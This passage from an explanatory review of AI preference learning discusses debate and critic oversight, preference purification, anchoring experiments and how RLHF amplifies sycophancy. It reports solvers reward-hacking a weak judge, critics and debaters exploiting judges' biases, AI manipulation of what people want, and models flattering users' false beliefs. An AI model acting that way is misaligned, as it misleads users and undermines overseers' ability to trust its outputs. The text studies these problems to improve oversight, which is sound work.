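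These participants had no stake in surgery or Lojban, so their errors were passive. The experiments used old models, laypeople and very hard topics, and Recchia and colleagues say their results provide little evidence about stronger methods.

### Giving the AI a critic

People might judge better if someone else looked for the contradictions. A developer can train one AI system to find fault with another's answers and show its objections to the judge. Most of the evidence on such training comes from experiments with AI judges, which are much cheaper than people but a poor substitute for them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in 14 of 20 settings, at least 70 per cent of the judge's errors were wrong answers it accepted. A critic that argues against every answer therefore works against the more common mistake.

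Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers. It voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In one version, a critic wrote an objection for the judge to read, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution.

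Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning to write solutions that only looked right to the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain at the peak is small, but the solver also held its accuracy through many more steps of training, which matters because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

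In early trials without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of up to 150 words, though these cut off some explanations that might have helped. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts it. A human judge would have different weaknesses, but training would still reward the critic for finding them.

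### Two advocates and a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge could recognise a right answer without being able to find it alone.

Early successes came from settings where the judge lacked information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not. Those judges had no reason to care which answer was right, whereas the campaigner already has a view.

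Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges with strong prior beliefs in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed factual claims before and after hearing from an AI. One claim concerned whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In half of the 896 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds and the judge could question them. In the other half, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

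| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | One adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | One adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Mainstream judges did 15.2 points better with debate than with a single adviser, mostly because the single adviser talked them out of right answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of sessions with one adviser, compared with 8.6 per cent of sessions with a debate. Sceptics did 4.7 points better with debate than with a single adviser, but the difference was not significant.

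Debate corrected about 62 per cent of the wrong answers that judges had held with low confidence, but only a third of those held with high confidence. A single adviser corrected 42 per cent of the high-confidence errors, though this difference from debate could be due to chance.

The study is encouraging, but it is a weak test of whether debate can correct beliefs that people hold out of loyalty to their side. Mainstream and sceptical judges started out almost equally accurate, so the sceptics' general outlook can't have misled them much about these particular claims. Someone who distrusts vaccines may have no feelings about cloth masks, for example.

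*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims more closely tied to a prior belief. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a specific claim about how the United States regulated them. About half of the 507 human participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Among those who read a debate and judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among those who had a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after).

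A judge who dropped all prior beliefs and guessed between the two options would be right 50 per cent of the time on average, so about half of the gain from debate could have come from people becoming less sure of a false belief. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim instead of the one debated, 58.4 per cent were right, not significantly better than chance. The topics were also obscure, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and few people's sense of identity depends on their beliefs about such topics.

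Combining judges' votes raised accuracy further. When the researchers grouped the votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Talking the debate over in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. The gain from voting fits the jury theorem, since the debate had made the average judge more often right than wrong.

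Debate helped AI judges much less than it helped people. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, debate lowered its accuracy on the specific claims slightly, from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. Many of these models probably had the facts already, which left less room for debate to improve their accuracy. But a developer who replaces human judges with cheaper AI ones can't assume that debate will bring the same benefits.

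Debaters can also sway judges by exploiting their cognitive biases. In an experiment with 369 human judges, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetoric designed to do this shifted verdicts towards whichever side used it.

Another problem with both studies of prior beliefs is that the single adviser used for comparison argued for an assigned side and was wrong half the time, whereas an ordinary chatbot gives its best answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than after simply seeing a leading model's answer.

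### When the judge is wrong in unknown places

Some questions are too large for any person to judge, such as whether a million-line program is safe. Debaters would have to break them into smaller questions and consult a person only about the ones they still disagree on. The procedure then depends on many human answers, some of them wrong. In May 2025 Irving, writing for the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), analysed how such a procedure could stay safe.

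Asking each question several times would remove only random errors, and designers don't know where all the systematic ones are. Irving therefore assumes only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. That assumption doesn't make an ordinary debate safe, even if ε is only 1 per cent, because a false conclusion might need just one wrong answer in a chain of 20, and a skilled debater would look for a chain that includes a question people get wrong.

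In his proposed version of debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human answers to them with anything he likes. If Alice can win anyway, her argument doesn't depend on people being right about any particular small set of questions.

For example, suppose there are 100 equally common questions and ε is 3 per cent, so Bob can rewrite three answers. If Alice's case is a single chain of five answers, he can break it by rewriting one. If she has four separate arguments for the same conclusion that share no questions, at least one remains intact. The drawback is that Alice will lose some debates in which she is right but has only one argument.

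A list of every question Bob rejects would be impossibly long. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob and asking it about each question as it comes up, resetting it each time to keep it consistent. A random sample of questions would show whether the copy rejects more questions than it is allowed to. But the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance. The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited abilities, and it is less clear what happens with real debaters.

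The fraction also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that fall mostly within that 1 per cent. The designer can watch debaters to measure which questions they ask, but then has to assume that people judge those questions reliably.

In a comment on the analysis, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI alignment, asked how anyone could know what ε should be. Measuring an error rate requires right answers to compare with, and many important questions have none. One reply was that designers could sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with plenty of time. If such a team rechecked 300 randomly chosen answers and found no errors, the designers could be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate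 was below 1 per cent. But the team would count only the errors it could recognise, so it would miss a bias the experts share with everyone else.

Another suggestion in the reply, made without enthusiasm, was to raise ε until the method stops being useful for the task and then lower it a little. This would show how much error the method can tolerate and still be useful, not how much error people make.

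The discussion also raised a difficulty with narrow topics, since all the questions that bear on one topic may make up less than ε of the total. Questions about one town's bridge toll are surely far less than 1 per cent of what people ask, so Bob could rewrite every human answer about the toll, and Alice could never prove anything that depended on those answers. Counting only questions about the toll would avoid this, but the designer would then need to know how often people are wrong about the toll.

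### Helping the campaigner

A developer who holds this view would start by splitting the question put to the toll campaigner in two. The site could ask her which answer is more accurate and which explains the toll more clearly, instead of which is better. If she chose A for its clarity, she could then say so without endorsing its traffic figures. If she knew that the toll had failed and picked A to support her side, she could still do that, but only by answering the accuracy question dishonestly.

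If she had compared a summer month with a winter month, a critic could point this out in a sentence or two. Help should work best in this case, since she has the relevant records and wants to read them correctly. The critic should come from outside the conversation, because a single adviser that agrees with her might only make her more certain.

It is much less clear how a debate would affect her if she is protecting a belief. She would hear about the seasonal dip, but the other debater would also offer the roadworks and the faulty counters as excuses, and would argue for them more persuasively than she could. Nobody in these experiments had given up months of evenings for the claim they were judging. The nearest evidence is that debate corrected only a third of confident errors about COVID-19. Whether people respond to evidence in the same way when they are defending a belief as when they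 are merely confident in it is a question for psychology.

The developer could also show her what the system has inferred from her choices. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method that puts a preference model's inferences about a person into ordinary language. The person can confirm or remove each inference, or in another version edit it, and the model then uses these corrections when it estimates what the person wants. The campaigner might read that she prefers answers that say the toll worked, and remove that inference because she wants the truth about traffic. The correction would then have her own authority, which a correction from someone else judging her biases would lack.

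She might equally leave the inference in, or strike it out because it is embarrassing. Someone still has to interpret her response, which may depend on how the system words the inference. In the delivery game, people gave different answers to differently worded questions, but the researchers had taught them the point values and could tell which answers fitted those values. Nobody has taught the campaigner how much a good answer about her toll is worth to her. If two fair wordings lead her to opposite choices, a developer can't assume that either one revealed a preference she already had.

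## The view that there are no true preferences behind the errors

On this view, if two fair wordings lead the campaigner to opposite choices, she may have no real preference for either wording to capture. Armstrong and Mindermann allowed that people may have real preferences that behaviour cannot reveal, but this view holds that many preferences don't exist until somebody asks about them. A developer who "corrects" a rater's answer would then be inventing a preference and attributing it to her.

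Economists have argued for longer than AI researchers about whether people have true preferences behind their errors. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked what price they would sell it for. Both groups could go home with the same mug or the same money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Being handed a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

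### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists deal with such cases using a method that the philosopher Daniel Hausman named preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without the mistakes, and use those corrected choices to measure what is good for that person. A value learner does much the same when Alice stops for doughnuts and it infers that she really prefers the cafe.

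Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that trying to recover true preferences by removing errors treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts through poor attention, memory and self-control. No economist believes this literally, but without some similar assumption there is no reason to expect consistent preferences to remain once the errors are removed.

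Their example is a customer called Joe, who takes whichever is at the front of a cafeteria counter, cream cake or fruit. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudges", want the cafeteria's manager to arrange the counter so that customers are better off by their own judgement. Sunstein and Thaler describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. SuperReasoner is an imaginary person who has all of these and is otherwise exactly like Joe. Would he choose the same food however the counter was arranged?

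SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But Joe's concerns may not settle how much enjoyment is worth how much health, and if they don't, calculation can't settle it either. SuperReasoner then has two good options and a slight inclination towards the one displayed in front. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following this inclination. If they are right, a choice that depends on the display need not be an error. If rationality required ranking every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, and there would be little reason to call it Joe's.

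### Correcting a patient's gambles

In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed one of the more careful methods of purification. They designed it for a situation much like a value learner's, in which a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's earlier, inconsistent answers to questions about hypothetical gambles.

The Allais paradox illustrates this with money instead of health. People first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000. Many choose the certain $500,000 in the first case and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second.

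This combination violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Under the theory, people multiply the value of each prize by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the higher total. Let $500,000 be worth 1, $2,500,000 be worth v, and nothing be worth 0. The certain money is better in the first choice only if 1 > 0.1v + 0.89, so v must be below 1.1. The larger prize is better in the second choice only if 0.1v > 0.11, so v must be above 1.1.

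The doctor explains the conflict by supposing that people distort probabilities. Suppose the patient treats 99 per cent as 95, 11 per cent as 19, and 10 per cent as 18. Both choices then fit v = 1.2. In the first choice, the gamble is worth 0.18 × 1.2 + 0.77 = 0.986, where 0.77 is the rest of the 95 per cent chance of winning something. This is less than the certain 1. In the second choice, the larger prize is worth 0.18 × 1.2 = 0.216 and the smaller one 0.19. The doctor then keeps v = 1.2 but restores the true probabilities. The first gamble is now worth 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.89 = 1.01, so the doctor concludes that the patient's true preference is to gamble with the half million.

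Infante and colleagues ask where the patient's error was. The patient had just read in the question that something had a 1 per cent chance, and would be very unlikely to give a different figure if asked. The patient chose as if the probabilities were different, but that doesn't show that the patient believed they were.

Infante and colleagues do not object to the arithmetic itself. A doctor who has to make a decision may need to tidy the answers into a usable model, just as an economist mapping unemployment may have to pick one address for a worker with two homes. They call this regularisation. A developer could likewise defend a reward model as a convenient summary of inconsistent ratings, without claiming that its scores describe preferences the raters already had.

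### Can purification do without an inner agent?

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions the charge that purified preferences have no basis in psychology. He imagines that Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. We can then conclude from these facts about Joe that his considered preference is for fruit, without assuming an inner agent.

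Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply, in their own *On the Econ within*, by adding details to the story. Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that life should have room for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror and isn't hungry. In the cafeteria, if he had brought too little money for cake, he might equally regret having to eat the fruit. We need a reason to prefer Joe's judgement at the mirror, and asking him which judgement reflects his true self may only produce another answer that depends on where he is when asked.

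This part of the dispute depends on whether Joe's regret about eating the cake changes with the setting. If he regretted it in every setting, even while eating, Hausman's conclusion would be hard to reject. But if his regret changes, we can't use it to identify the mistake.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, agrees with Hausman that purification doesn't need an inner agent. Purified preferences could be the ones a person ought to have, given her desires and commitments, whether or not she has them yet. Thoma argues that purification still fails when those desires are vague, and gives an example about renting a flat:

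| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Near |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

Someone who only counts advantages prefers home D to home C, because D is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D, because E is larger and nearer to nature. But she also prefers C to E, because C has a shorter commute and is nearer to nature. An estate agent could therefore keep her switching from C to D to E and back to C indefinitely, charging a small fee each time.

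Thoma accepts that a person whose preferences among three flats form a circle ought to break it. But the person could do so by reversing any one of the three preferences, and perhaps nothing she wants determines which. Until she decides, there may be no fact about which flat is best by her own standards. The precision fallacy is to infer, from the fact that she ought to have precise preferences, that an economist can already measure them.

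### Preferences that form during the question

Many experiments provide evidence that the way researchers ask for a preference helps to create it. In a preference reversal, people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. For instance, someone may choose a high chance of a small prize over a low chance of a large one, yet demand more money to give up the chance of the large one. Infante and colleagues point out that neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method.

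Judging options one at a time can also reverse a preference. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment in which one political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to a district, and another would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who assessed the candidates separately favoured the first, probably because a number of jobs is hard to judge on its own. People who saw them side by side favoured the second. Raters who score chatbot answers one at a time could therefore rank them differently from raters who compare them in pairs.

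Ariely and colleagues' first experiment took place in a business school class. They showed 55 students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random draw could turn one of their answers into a real purchase.

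Social security numbers have nothing to do with the value of a keyboard, but students with numbers above the median offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the rest. The gap between the fifth of the class with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest was larger still:

| Product | Average offer, lowest numbers | Average offer, highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
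| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Yet over 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the rare wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues explain this with the example of a student whose number ends in 25. She might have only a vague idea that ordinary wine is worth between $5 and $30 to her, and rare wine between $10 and $50. If she happens to say yes to the ordinary bottle at $25, the rare one must be worth more than $25 to her. Her later answers fit the first one, which could easily have been no. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, and it makes a rater's consistency weak evidence that she had a preference before anyone asked.

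The students may not have known enough about the products, so Ariely and colleagues ran an experiment in which everyone knew exactly what they were pricing. They played an unpleasant 30-second tone to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some first considered whether they would hear it again if paid 10 cents, and others if paid 50 cents. Over nine trials, the first group demanded an average of about 40 cents to hear such tones, and the second group about 60 cents.

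Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found only very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that the 2012 study found no significant effect on what people would pay for any of six products, while a Swedish study found a significant effect for five out of six products. Field experiments with real payments found weak effects or none. Another team failed to replicate the experiment with the tone, though Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that the arbitrary number had a comparable effect relative to the prices, which were all lower in the replication.

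Yoon and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 392 undergraduates and found strong effects, near the middle of the range of earlier results. Their pooled analysis also supports the effect and shows no sign that selective publication produced it. It didn't matter much whether the number came from a social security card or a computer, or whether the study took place in a class or a laboratory. Arbitrary numbers had more influence when people found them plausible as prices. The effect is probably real, but the threefold gaps among 55 students are a poor estimate of its usual size.

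These experiments support the claim that people's preferences are vague, which is weaker than the claim that people have none. A student who would pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for a bottle, depending on her number, would still refuse to pay $100. Preference training also relies mostly on comparisons, and comparisons between similar products were stable in these experiments. That is reassuring for a developer whose raters compare a clear answer with a muddled one, but less so when raters have to weigh accuracy against kindness, which is more like Joe's choice between fruit and cake.

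### Agreed standards instead of preferences

If ratings don't reveal a settled preference, a developer needs something else to aim at. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose standards that fit each AI system's social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A narrow tool would have standards for its particular task, while a general chatbot would have standards for being a good assistant.

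This changes what a developer asks raters. A pharmacist who warns a customer not to combine two medicines is following a professional standard, and doesn't have to work out whether the customer prefers warnings or reassurance. Similarly, a rater could judge whether an answer meets an agreed standard of accuracy without saying which answer she likes better overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods mix up these two kinds of judgement.

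Li gives the example of hospitals, where nurses may focus on the whole patient and on speaking up for them, while physicians may focus on diagnosis and treatment. A system trained on their pooled preferences could lose this difference, but setting separate standards for each role would preserve it. Li warns, however, that negotiation puts the burden on communities to work out and communicate their values. Groups without the institutions to do this well could end up with worse systems, adding to existing inequalities.

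A more basic difficulty is that negotiators are subject to the same influences as anyone else. If the wording of a question can create a preference, so can the agenda of a meeting. Toll supporters on a committee might sincerely argue that a good assistant gives "both sides" of the traffic figures, even though they would never have thought of this rule if the figures had favoured them. Anyone who objects that the committee fooled itself is claiming that its members would have agreed on something else if they had reasoned better, and negotiation was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

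Negotiation does have one advantage over individual ratings. People who agree on a general rule before they know which disputes it will affect have less opportunity to bend it in their own favour.

### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw a different conclusion from the same evidence. They think that if asking people for their preferences changes those preferences, and using AI systems changes them further, designers should take responsibility for the changes. They distinguish between passing wants, practical goals, a person's sense of identity, and lasting values, which can conflict and shift at different speeds. People also often value an option more after choosing it, and value the rejected one less, especially if their original preference was weak.

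Kanwal and Tran therefore describe alignment as a control problem, in which an AI system's actions affect both the world and what people want. In their view, designers should make sure that people's values develop coherently, with good information and without manipulation, in ways people endorse on reflection. Designers should also make sure that people keep the power to act while they are still uncertain.

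To apply this, a designer has to distinguish manipulation from good advice. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that nobody yet has a principled way to do so. One proposal would penalise an AI for any difference between what a person wants after talking to it and what the person would have wanted if it had done nothing, but this would also penalise it for changing what people want by giving them true information. If the toll campaigner studied the traffic records, for example, she might stop wanting tolls on other bridges.

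Another proposal counts influence as good if it moves people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result and doesn't know how to train an AI to aim at it. An AI could instead provide information while being indifferent to what people end up wanting. Byrnes objects that nobody can explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it, and that changing people's beliefs tends to change their desires. A designer could also let people judge which influence is good, but an AI might gradually shift that judgement too.

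Byrnes suspects that the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. People feel that a choice is their own if it starts with them and has no earlier cause, and that someone else manipulated them if the choice started with that person. But every choice has earlier causes, so an AI that understood people very well would have little use for the distinction. People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

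A commenter suggests that there must be a natural definition, because any capable mind divides its problems into parts, and the processes that work on one part must not overwrite the goals of the others. Byrnes replies that people don't have separate processes like this, but keep the overall goal in the back of their minds while they work on one part. The commenter answers that people often lose sight of the overall goal.

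Byrnes is writing about future AI with motives modelled on the human brain and declines to comment on language models, but Kanwal and Tran's proposal needs the same distinction. They can probably rule out the clearest cases without a general definition of manipulation, since inventing traffic records to change someone's mind is manipulation on any reasonable account. The hard cases are those where the system says only true things but chooses which ones to mention.

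### Mistakes that need no inner agent

Suppose a thirsty woman drinks from a glass that she thinks holds water, but it holds cleaning fluid. We can tell she has made a mistake just from knowing that she wanted water and was wrong about what was in the glass. We don't have to assume that she has a complete ranking of all possible drinks, or that there is a perfectly rational agent inside her who has one.

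Infante and colleagues accept cases like this. When energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, many customers fail to choose the cheapest tariff. Infante and colleagues think it reasonable to call this a mistake, because customers presumably want to pay less and the tariffs can be ranked by price without reference to anyone's state of mind. No such ranking exists for mugs or cakes. The criticism of purification therefore applies to choices that remain unsettled when people have the facts, and gives a developer no reason to leave factual errors uncorrected.

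Even unsettled preferences can rule some options out. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggest discarding choices that people made when they couldn't pay attention or process the information properly. They would then rank one option above another only if the person's remaining choices between them didn't depend on the context. Thoma thinks such approaches avoid the precision fallacy because they can leave some pairs unranked.

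A value learner could do the same. Suppose a rater cares about accuracy and kindness, but the weight she gives to accuracy varies between 0.3 and 0.7 with what she has just been reading, and kindness gets the rest. Three answers have these marks out of ten:

| Answer | Accuracy | Kindness | Total if accuracy has weight 0.3 | Total if accuracy has weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
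| Y | 5 | 8 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Z | 4 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Z is the worst option at every weight, so a learner can safely conclude that she prefers X and Y to Z. Whether she prefers X or Y depends on the day, so the learner should not conclude that she prefers one to the other.

A standard reward model can't leave her preference between X and Y open, because it gives every answer a single score. If she picks Y 60 per cent of the time, then with β = 1 the fitted scores differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in Y's favour. After training with λ = 10, a language model that started out giving X and Y equally often would give Y about 98 per cent of the time.

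### What the campaigner's click records

On this view, the toll campaigner may have had no preference between the two answers until she had to choose one on the site. She might have picked A after an evening with her fellow campaigners and B after a morning with the traffic records. Her label shows what she chose in one setting, so the developer has no grounds for treating it as her true preference or as a distortion of it.

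But whether the toll cut traffic doesn't depend on her preferences. If she wants the truth and sincerely believes A is accurate, she is like the woman with the glass, and the developer can correct her mistake without a theory of her inner self. If she has the facts and is torn between accuracy and loyalty, she is more like Joe at the counter, and there may be no mistake to correct.

A developer who follows Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wouldn't have to decide which of these she is. If the agreed standard for an assistant requires accurate figures, A fails it whatever her reasons were, and her click can still count as evidence about tone. This approach works only if the people who agreed on the standard, some of whom may have campaigned with her, did not make an exception for causes like hers.

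The developer might also show her the same pair again a month later to see whether her preference is stable. But choosing A the first time may have made her think better of it and worse of B, so she could pick A again even if her first choice was arbitrary.

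## Does training on flawed feedback shrink the errors or amplify them?

Correcting labels, helping raters and negotiating standards all cost money, and developers could save most of it if training removed people's errors by itself. Averaging cancels random errors, but that may not be enough, because training can make an error that many raters share more common in the finished model than it was among the raters.

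Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, an error that is unusually easy to measure because researchers can put a false belief into a prompt and count how often a model endorses it.

### How a small lean grows

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and a model can either agree or give the accurate answer. The accurate answer is worth 1 point more, but raters add 1.5 points to an answer that agrees with the user, so they value the agreeable answer 0.5 points more. With β = 1, they choose it with probability logistic(0.5), or 62 per cent, and the reward model learns to score it 0.5 points above the accurate answer instead of 1 point below.

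The last step of training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.5λ). If the language model starts out giving each answer half the time, λ = 4 multiplies even odds by e², or 7.4, and the model ends up agreeing about 88 per cent of the time. Raters who added nothing for agreement would have produced a very different model:

| λ | Agreeable answers if raters add 1.5 for agreement | Agreeable answers if raters add nothing |
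|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 27% |
| 2 | 73% | 12% |
| 4 | 88% | 2% |

At λ = 1 the model copies the raters' split, and at higher values it exaggerates whichever answer they favour on average. Raters who give no extra credit for agreement still pick the wrong answer 27 per cent of the time, but at λ = 4 a model trained on their choices gives it only 2 per cent of the time. This is the most favourable case for the averaging view. Horter and colleagues got the opposite result with a fixed β and a real language model, which ended up choosing the correct answer far less often than their simulated raters did.

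Other kinds of machine learning have the same problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, review older work in which image classifiers exaggerated the links between gender and activity in their training data. The size of the effect depended on the model, the amount of data and the length of training, and it didn't simply shrink as the dataset grew. They also suggest that stress or overwork might shift raters' judgments in the same direction, and that averaging would not remove that shift. They have no data on this yet.

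### When training raises agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia give the general rule in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Then

rise in agreement = Cov(A, e^(λr)) / average of e^(λr)

where r is the learned reward, and both the covariance and the average are taken over the answers the model gave before this training. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have the higher values of e^(λr). In the example with λ = 4, we can set the accurate answer's reward to 0 and the agreeable one's to 0.5, so e^(λr) is 1 for the accurate answer and 7.39 for the agreeable one. The average is 4.19 and the covariance is 1.60. Dividing gives 0.38, which is the rise from 50 to 88 per cent.

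The rise also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it knew the subject well and agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the same training would raise this to about 7 per cent. The model would then be about seven times as sycophantic as before, but still far more accurate than raters who choose the agreeable answer 62 per cent of the time. Whether training amplifies errors therefore depends on whether the trained model is compared with the model before training or with the raters.

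Stronger training can sometimes reduce an error that lighter training amplifies. Suppose agreeing answers always earn a reward of 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth, which is unusually clear, earns 3. Corrections earn only 0.3 on average, so light training favours agreement. If the language model starts out agreeing half the time, λ = 0.5 raises agreement to 55 per cent. But λ = 2 lowers it to 15 per cent, because the model learns to give the clear correction. If a few agreeing answers were unusually charming, stronger training could instead increase agreement.

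Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the raters. Only a comparison between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can show which kind raters favour, so they define the raters' bias on these mixed pairs as the average of

ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the share of raters who would choose the agreeing answer. In the first example p is 62 per cent and the bias is 0.5. If people's choices fit the standard formula, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when this number is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the bias has to be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors. For instance, if every p lies between 10 and 90 per cent and the reward model misjudges it by 2 points on average, a bias above 0.22 is enough.

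Counting votes can give the wrong answer here. Suppose raters choose most agreeing answers over a correction 60 per cent of the time, but one agreeing answer in ten is so grovelling that they choose it only 1 per cent of the time. They choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons, yet the bias is −0.09. Very light training would slightly reduce agreement, but training with λ above about 0.1 would increase it, because the model would learn to agree without grovelling.

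### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, or had the user challenge the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with public reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons.

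The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. This share was similar across reward models that differed in size by more than a factor of ten.

They then drew several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers selects more strongly for a high score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. They also found that a language model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

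So the same reward can amplify an error on one question and correct it on another, and in this test it corrected errors more often than it amplified them. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers produced the two sets of answers by instructing a model to support the user or to put accuracy first, and some of the difference in scores may reflect an encouraging or stern tone.

They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty c from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

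c = (1/λ) × ln(M₁/M₀)

M₁ is the average of e^(λr) over agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over correcting ones. If the formula gives a negative number, there is no penalty. Among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this penalty yields the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

In the worked example c is 0.5, which brings agreement back from 88 to 50 per cent. That stops the amplification, but the model still agrees with a false belief half the time. Removing the raters' whole bonus of 1.5 would lower agreement to 2 per cent, but a developer who looks only at these labels sees the net gap of 0.5 and can't tell how large the bonus was.

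The penalty also requires a program that detects agreement and identifies false beliefs. If the penalty applied to true beliefs as well, it would discourage the model from telling people they are right. Because agreement can be implicit, a model trained with the penalty might learn to agree in ways the program misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite 2024 work in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score from the reward.

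### What people's ratings reward

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. For a while this preference was the standard explanation of sycophancy.

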